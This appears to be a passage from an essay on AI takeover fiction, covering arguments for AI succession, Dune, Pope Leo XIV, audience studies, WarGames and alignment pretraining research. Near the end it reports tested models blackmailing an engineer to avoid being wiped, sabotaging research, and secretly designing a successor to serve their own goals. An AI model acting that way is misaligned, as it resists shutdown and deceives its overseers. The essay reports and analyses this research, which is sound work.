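Other writers think humanity should step aside because its successors will be better. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw and welcomed a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) draws a loose parallel with evolution, comparing industrial machines without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. Moravec expected machines with the skills of reptiles next, and then robots that learned like mammals.

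In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, part of which Elon University has preserved, Moravec said that robots would no more mean humanity's extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents' generation. But parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, whereas Moravec's robots would replace people who could otherwise have gone on having children.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, has a more careful argument. He set it out in four steps in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

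1. Nobody runs the world, and people don't agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. The fourth step of his argument, that the most intelligent beings eventually gain power, is open to doubt because the most intelligent people have rarely run the world, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. Even if all four steps are right, they show only what will happen. People may still regret it, and Patel, who accepts every step, still worries about it.

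In *The future of AI*, Sutton calls for us to embrace the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good", and according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has warned against keeping AI in an inferior position. Speaking with Patel, he is more cautious and accepts that some outcomes could be bad.

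Sutton's main reason for pride is that, from "the point of view of the universe", designed minds are its fourth great stage, after stars, planets and life. Williams would reply that the universe has no point of view. If he is right, Sutton is describing what he himself admires, and other people can admire something else.

Patel objects that kinship isn't reason enough to hand over the future. The Nazis were human, and nobody would happily give the future to a generation of them just because they were our descendants. A Russian tired of the tsar in 1900 would also have been wise to ask what kind of change would follow. Sutton answers that the current situation is "pretty bad", that most people already have little influence over the future, and that we should not feel entitled to control it just because we were here first.

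He also says that change should be voluntary, and a machine takeover fails that condition almost by definition.

The other difficulty is the meaning of "better". In his letter of 1863, Butler describes the machines of the future as "glorious creatures" free of avarice, jealousy and guilty consciences. But inanimate objects are free of these too, and that freedom is a virtue only in something that could feel them. If our successors felt nothing, then by Singer's standard nobody would inherit the Earth, and their discoveries would benefit no one.

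The argument is most persuasive if the machines lead rich and happy lives, and if people choose over many generations to have fewer children and leave more of the world to the machines. Machines would then succeed humans without a takeover. The robots in *R.U.R.* who may start a new race seem capable of love, but they inherit the Earth because other robots have killed nearly every human.

### *Dune* and the ban on thinking machines

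Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade in which people destroyed computers, thinking machines and conscious robots. Its chief commandment is still in force: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Early in the novel, an old woman explains the reason for it to the young hero, Paul Atreides. People had handed their thinking over to machines because they hoped it would set them free, but it only allowed *other people* who had machines to enslave them. (In later prequels by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson, the machines themselves are the rulers.)

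The case for the ban on machines that think like people starts from the idea that whoever does people's thinking for them will end up ruling them. A total ban is at least easy to understand, while a weaker rule, such as allowing only harmless machines, would leave people arguing about which machines are harmless, as the Erewhonians did for years about the mangle.

But someone still has to do the machines' work, and in *Dune* the people who can do it become powerful. Human calculators called Mentats advise the nobility. The Spacing Guild has a monopoly on travel between the stars because its navigators use a drug that helps them steer ships without computers. An order of women called the Bene Gesserit secretly directs marriages among the noble families to breed a man with superhuman powers. An emperor and the great noble houses are at the top of a rigid class system in which some people are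 slaves. Most people have little more say over the future than they would under Colossus, and they don't have the world peace it brings. In *Dune Messiah* (1969), Paul has become emperor and estimates that the wars in his name have killed 61 billion people.

Supporters of the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels could reply that human rulers are easier to get rid of. They grow old, quarrel with their heirs, and need soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Herbert undercuts this reply in *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), in which Paul Atreides's son has turned himself into something close to a giant worm and has ruled for 3,500 years. Real tyrants can't do that, so the reply is stronger outside the novels. But the ban only keeps power with humans, and it matters a great deal which humans hold it.

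### Leo XIV on responsibility

Pope Leo XIV has defended human authority without calling for a ban on thinking machines. On 30 October 2026 he spoke to AI researchers at a Vatican meeting. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of AI, co-sponsored the meeting (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, 2026). In the Italian text of the address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) rejects the idea that AI's future is already decided, whereas Sutton thinks succession is inevitable. Leo says people have a responsibility to guide AI's uses, change them and sometimes refuse them.

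Leo then says that machines are instruments, not persons. They have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from the inside what love or responsibility means. Giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave the people they harm facing "an entity without a face". He also wants effective and informed human control over all decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and encourages governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

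His argument about responsibility applies to ordinary cases, such as a hospital's AI giving a patient the wrong dose. The patient's family needs somebody who can explain the error, pay for it and stop it from happening again. If the law treated the AI as the culprit, the hospital and the manufacturer might both escape liability, and the AI might have no money. Companies are legal persons too, and people can sue them because they have assets and directors. An AI with insurance and a human guarantor might therefore not obscure much about who is responsible, and the danger comes from legal personality that releases the humans from liability.

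This argument would hold even if Leo were wrong about what machines feel, because it can still be wrong to blame a being that suffers for somebody else's decision. His case against giving machines rights is weaker, because if some future machine could feel pain, Singer's principle and the argument about slavery would both apply to it. Unlike *Dune*, Leo treats authority mainly as a duty. People must stay in charge so that somebody can be held to account, but this doesn't entitle them to rule as they please.

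### Whether hostile machines flatter us

Stories about machines exterminating humanity can still flatter it by treating humans as important enough to hate. In *Hatred Is Still Attention*, Weston (2026) complains that fictional machines are always judging, hunting or imitating humans. "If the machines hate us, we matter", he writes. He imagines a future in which the machines solve most of our problems and then turn to their own wars, discoveries and trade disputes. Humanity ends up as a layer in the rock, along with many chicken bones, and the paper about it receives 37 citations. Writers avoid this future partly because competence removes the crises that plots depend on. A failing oxygen recycler can't sustain an episode if someone warns the captain and the backup is already running.

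Williams noticed something similar in religion. Luther thought humans were wretched sinners, but also that God was paying close attention to them. Being the worst creatures in the universe would still set humans apart in a way. In stories where machines put humanity on trial, the machines take God's role, and Gray and Herbison compare them with the avenging angels of the Old Testament.

Some takeover stories can fairly be accused of exaggerating how much humans matter to machines. The charge fits Agent Smith in *The Matrix* and AM in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which arranges its whole existence around five people. It doesn't fit the mechanical flies of Regis III in Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible*, which have no interest in anyone and leave Rohan thinking that not everything in the universe is for us. Nor does it fit Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer whose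 hydroelectric project floods an anthill, or the AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the ants and the people are merely in the way.

The charge of vanity also doesn't show that a hostile machine is unlikely. A man who thinks his neighbours are plotting against him may be vain and still be right.

Weston's alternative is attractive too. Williams describes people who find it thrilling that humans are tiny and the universe is vast, and he suspects the philosopher Bertrand Russell was one of them. Russell's friend Frank Ramsey said he was less impressed by the size of the universe. If there is no cosmic scale of importance, neither a machine's indifference nor its hatred can determine whether we are important.

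### Opposing a takeover without claiming supremacy

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. This showed that horses and steel could win a battle, but not who ought to rule Peru. A machine takeover would be the same sort of evidence. People who believed that human interests count for more could still believe it in captivity without contradicting themselves. If humans kept control of the Earth for another million years, that wouldn't show that they deserved it either.

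A person can also oppose a takeover without believing that humans matter more than other beings. Stirner fights the tiger without claiming to be its superior. The massacres in *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator* are also wrong under Singer's principle of equal consideration, because billions of people have an interest in staying alive, and that interest needs no extra weight to count.

Neither reason works as well against kind rulers. Colossus promises to end war and famine, and the humanoids keep everyone safe. If people were happier under such machines, a strict follower of Singer might have to join Williams's collaborators. Opponents of machine rule would need to argue that people have a right to govern themselves even when someone else could govern them better.

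People could refuse machine rule because they want to govern themselves, without claiming supremacy, just as Norwegians can refuse to be governed from Stockholm without thinking they are better than Swedes or wanting to govern Sweden. But the same argument would apply to machines if they ever wanted self-government, and people who relied on it would then have to explain why the machines should keep taking orders. If the human governments in "The Second Renaissance" had used this argument, they would have had to explain that to Zero One.

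## What the stories do to audiences and to AI models

Takeover films reach far more people than philosophers' arguments about human supremacy, but it is hard to tell whether the films change what anyone thinks. People who already fear robots may choose to watch films about dangerous robots, so comparing fans with everyone else is weak evidence that the films caused the fear. In the better studies, researchers decide at random who sees what. Companies now also train AI models on huge collections of text that include takeover stories.

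### Killer robots and science fiction fans

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using *The Terminator* to scare people. Both sides assume that such language influences the public.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that assumption in a 2018 study, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of them about killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that the robots would be fresh in their minds. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's answers.

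Neither the order of the questions nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" got as much support as a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that people fear the weapons, whatever they are called.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is only a correlation, and people who distrust the armed forces may simply enjoy films that fit their views. Among the keenest fans, those who answered the film questions first were more opposed than the rest. This is better evidence because they did not choose the order of the questions, but the group was small. If a tenth of the sample were keen fans (a hypothetical figure), the comparison would be between two groups of about 50 people, and chance could easily produce a difference that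 large.

The films may still affect everyone else, even though the survey detected no effect on them. Being asked about *The Terminator* is a much weaker influence than watching it, and most Americans who have never seen the film still know what it is about, so researchers can't find a comparison group that has never heard of killer robots. But when Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

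*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. *Colossus* might likewise make readers more accepting of sabotage without changing their opinion of computers, but nobody seems to have tested that.

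### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used news headlines to test the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms, such as misinformation and biased decisions. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British.

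Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated various risks. The table compares people who read about catastrophe with the control group.

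| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| How serious present harms would be (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely present harms are (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

An increase of 0.28 is the same as a little over a quarter of the readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. That is a fair amount for five headlines, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

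Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests would produce three or four positive results on average even if none of the effects existed, so the researchers applied a stricter standard. Only the two increases in the first row of the table and the +0.18 below them clearly meet it. The −0.42, the only figure in the table that supports the critics, narrowly missed that standard, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce the result.

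Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even after reading headlines about catastrophe. So the headlines don't seem to have distracted the public from present harms. They could still distract a government, because people can worry about both risks at once, but ministers who spend time on extinction have less time for problems like misinformation. A two-hour film might also have a different effect from a headline that takes seconds to read.

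People can also worry about extinction without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that talk of extinction had not led to lasting public pressure. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't see how the story involves them. Concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed. If the researchers are right, *R.U.R.* is better suited to building public pressure than *The Terminator*, because its robots replace human workers before they start killing people.

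### *WarGames* and the President's question

Surveys of the public can't show whether stories influence the few people who make policy. Carpenter notes in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that researchers have rarely studied this by observing policy-making itself. Carpenter did so by interviewing leading campaigners against killer robots and attending their events.

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reports that President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June, the night after it opened. The next Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he put down his notes and recounted the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey,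 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications, known as NSDD-145.

The film reached Reagan partly through personal connections. Lawrence Lasker, one of its two writers, had served hors d'oeuvres as a boy when the Reagans came to his parents' dinner parties. According to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway, signalled that he would call her, and arranged the screening.

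The plot was realistic because the writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They worried that the military would have closed its computers to outside telephone lines, but Ware told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. He had warned about the dangers of computer networks in a 1967 paper, but his warning reached a president only 16 years later, through the film.

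The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, explains the directive differently in its internal history, *American Cryptology Book IV*. The history attributes it to Soviet eavesdropping, poor security at the American embassy in Moscow, fears about computer break-ins, and a group of White House staff who wanted the NSA in charge. It doesn't list *WarGames* among the causes. It also says that the agency had been helping other departments with computer security since the late 1960s, and that the Defense Department's Computer Security Center opened in January 1981, more than two years before the film. This account isn't entirely reliable either, because it includes the exposure of John Walker's spy ring as a cause, and Walker was arrested eight months after Reagan signed the directive.

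The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 145* (1984) replaces an earlier directive, PD-24, and continues some of the work begun under it, so officials were already dealing with the problem. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer, was also the new directive's main author. Both explanations could be right, since people who have wanted a policy for years may get it only when the president asks a question. Without the film, a similar directive would probably have come sooner or later.

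The directive gave the NSA a large role in protecting computers outside the military, which alarmed members of Congress who didn't want a spy agency in charge of civilian machines. Congress took most of that role away in 1987. The film may have had a more lasting effect on Congress. The lawyer Kevin Bankston told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips of it while considering the first federal laws against hacking, the forerunners of today's main American anti-hacking law.

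A film that influences policy may influence a different policy from the one its makers had in mind. *WarGames* is also about letting a computer control nuclear missiles, and Lasker recalled that General James Hartinger, who commanded the air defence headquarters shown in the film, loved its message about keeping humans in the loop. But Reagan asked whether somebody could break into the computer, and the directive covers interception and intrusion, not who should launch missiles. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, says that Reagan had formed his views on nuclear weapons long before and that films didn't change them.

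New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing Washington. The case shows that a story can carry a warning from experts to someone with the power to act. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody keeps a list of the films that presidents watched but that had no effect on policy.

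Unlike most takeover stories, the film also raised a question that officials could check. Vessey could find out within a week whether outsiders could get into military computers. He would have had no such computer to inspect if a president had asked him in 1984 whether something like *The Terminator* could happen.

### How fiction could affect an AI model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. To do this well, it has to learn how different kinds of character usually behave. A detective looks for clues, and a computer in a film often resists being switched off, as HAL and Skynet do. If a company later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may predict what an AI would do and then do it, without necessarily hating anyone or believing that the films are true.

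Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Companies also train their models further, in a stage called post-training, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The old stories wouldn't matter if post-training replaced everything a model had learned about how AIs behave.

### Pretraining on good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which is small by current standards. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

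The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most of the text about AI. They trained the third on ordinary text plus artificial documents about AIs that behave badly, and the fourth on ordinary text plus documents about AIs that behave well. In both cases, the added documents made up about 1% of the total.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one dilemma, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model must design its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the model's own. The added documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the dilemmas. The researchers held out the other 1,503 and wrote no documents to match them.

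| What the model read | Misaligned answers, matching dilemmas | Misaligned answers, held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. It carried over to the held-out dilemmas, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The bad examples raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 45% to 51% on the matching dilemmas, and not at all on the others. Random choice would produce misaligned answers half the time, so neither figure suggests a strong preference for them.

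The rise to 51% didn't last through post-training either. After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, the one trained on text about badly behaved AIs gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. One possible reason is that a model that can recognise bad behaviour is easier to train to avoid it. The benefit of the good examples lasted. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

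Bad examples can still do harm. In other versions of the experiment, the researchers added the artificial documents only in the last part of pretraining. Some of the models trained on documents about badly behaved AIs at that stage were still worse than the ordinary model after post-training. Nobody has a good explanation for why the timing matters so much.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about fiction in particular. The filter took out 9.3% of the pretraining text, far more than science fiction could account for. It removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile references to characters such as HAL, so the fall from 45% to 31% could be due to missing news reports or safety research. The added documents also mixed science fiction passages and film plots with research papers, lectures and news articles.

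Cost also limited the researchers to one training run for each set of texts, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance. The models only chose between written answers, and they were too weak to carry out a plan to deceive anyone.

### The blackmail tests and the new stories

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI reads a company's emails and learns that the man about to wipe it is having an affair. Some of the models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the wipe.

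Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of such behaviour in Anthropic's own models. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, after also considering whether safety or capability training had rewarded the behaviour by accident. Nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of chats, which didn't prepare the model to act on its own with access to email. They think Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when it faced an unfamiliar situation, and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story.

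Another of their tests, in which Claude had a chance to sabotage cancer research, supports this. Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had another name. The safety training seems to have taught the model how *Claude* behaves, which helped less when it was playing another AI.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore gave the model different stories to fall back on. They had an AI write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to think and behave. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The AI characters set boundaries, stay calm and don't punish themselves for mistakes, and the narration explains what they are thinking.

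Further training on a large set of these stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories account for only part of this fall. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents made the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour 1.3 to 3 times lower than with the documents alone. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories helps. Emotional maturity may be important, or any AI character who is kind and honest might have the same effect.

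Training the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice worked better than training it on stories. A fairly small set of these conversations reduced misbehaviour almost to zero across three tests, including the blackmail test. Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave worked much less well, unless the AI also explained its reasons. The useful part of a story may be its explanation of the AI's reasons, which other kinds of text can also provide.

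Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment didn't test it. New stories could improve a model's behaviour even if old ones had never harmed it, perhaps by showing it what to do in situations its training left out.

A model could also have learned to blackmail people from other sources. Safety researchers publish detailed accounts of how an AI might resist shutdown, and newspapers report on them. In many thrillers, human characters discover an affair and use it for blackmail. To separate these influences, researchers would have to train two copies of a capable model, remove only the science fiction from one copy's training data, and give both the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues came closest, but they removed nearly everything about AI and used models too small for such a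 test.

### Whether writers should tell fewer takeover stories

A single writer who avoided takeover stories because they might make AI models worse would make almost no difference. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, or about one part in four million of the text that Tice and colleagues used. They added documents about badly behaved AIs equivalent to more than 38,000 such novels, which raised misaligned answers by six points at most. A hit like *The Terminator* has more influence because people keep writing about it, but that film has already been released.

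The companies are in a much better position to act, because they choose their models' training data. In the experiment, adding good examples worked far better than filtering out AI discussion, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. AI models wrote the documents in the main experiment, and a group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs for some of the other tests, so the companies don't need novelists to supply the examples. Training stories also don't have to entertain an audience, so they can be about something as ordinary as an AI patiently handling a rude customer.

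Giving up takeover stories would also be a loss for people. Ware's warning about open telephone lines reached the president because two screenwriters wanted to frighten an audience. The evidence that such stories mislead the public is too weak to justify losing the useful warnings among them.

A model can know about takeovers and still behave well. In many of the good examples that Tice and colleagues used, the AI considers the harmful option and rejects it. The model trained on filtered text, which contained hardly anything about AIs in dangerous situations, did worse than the model trained on these examples. A writer can therefore keep the danger and the temptation and change only the AI's decision. The story needn't be dull, since stories about people who resist temptation have held audiences for thousands of years.

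Many of the experts who took part in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* disliked the usual stories because they polarise opinion and draw attention away from what AI can do now. One pointed out that vivid scenarios are easy to talk about, but the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. That is a reason to want a wider range of stories, including some in which people lose control without any machine trying to take it. Forster wrote one in 1909 about people who no longer know how to repair the Machine they depend on.
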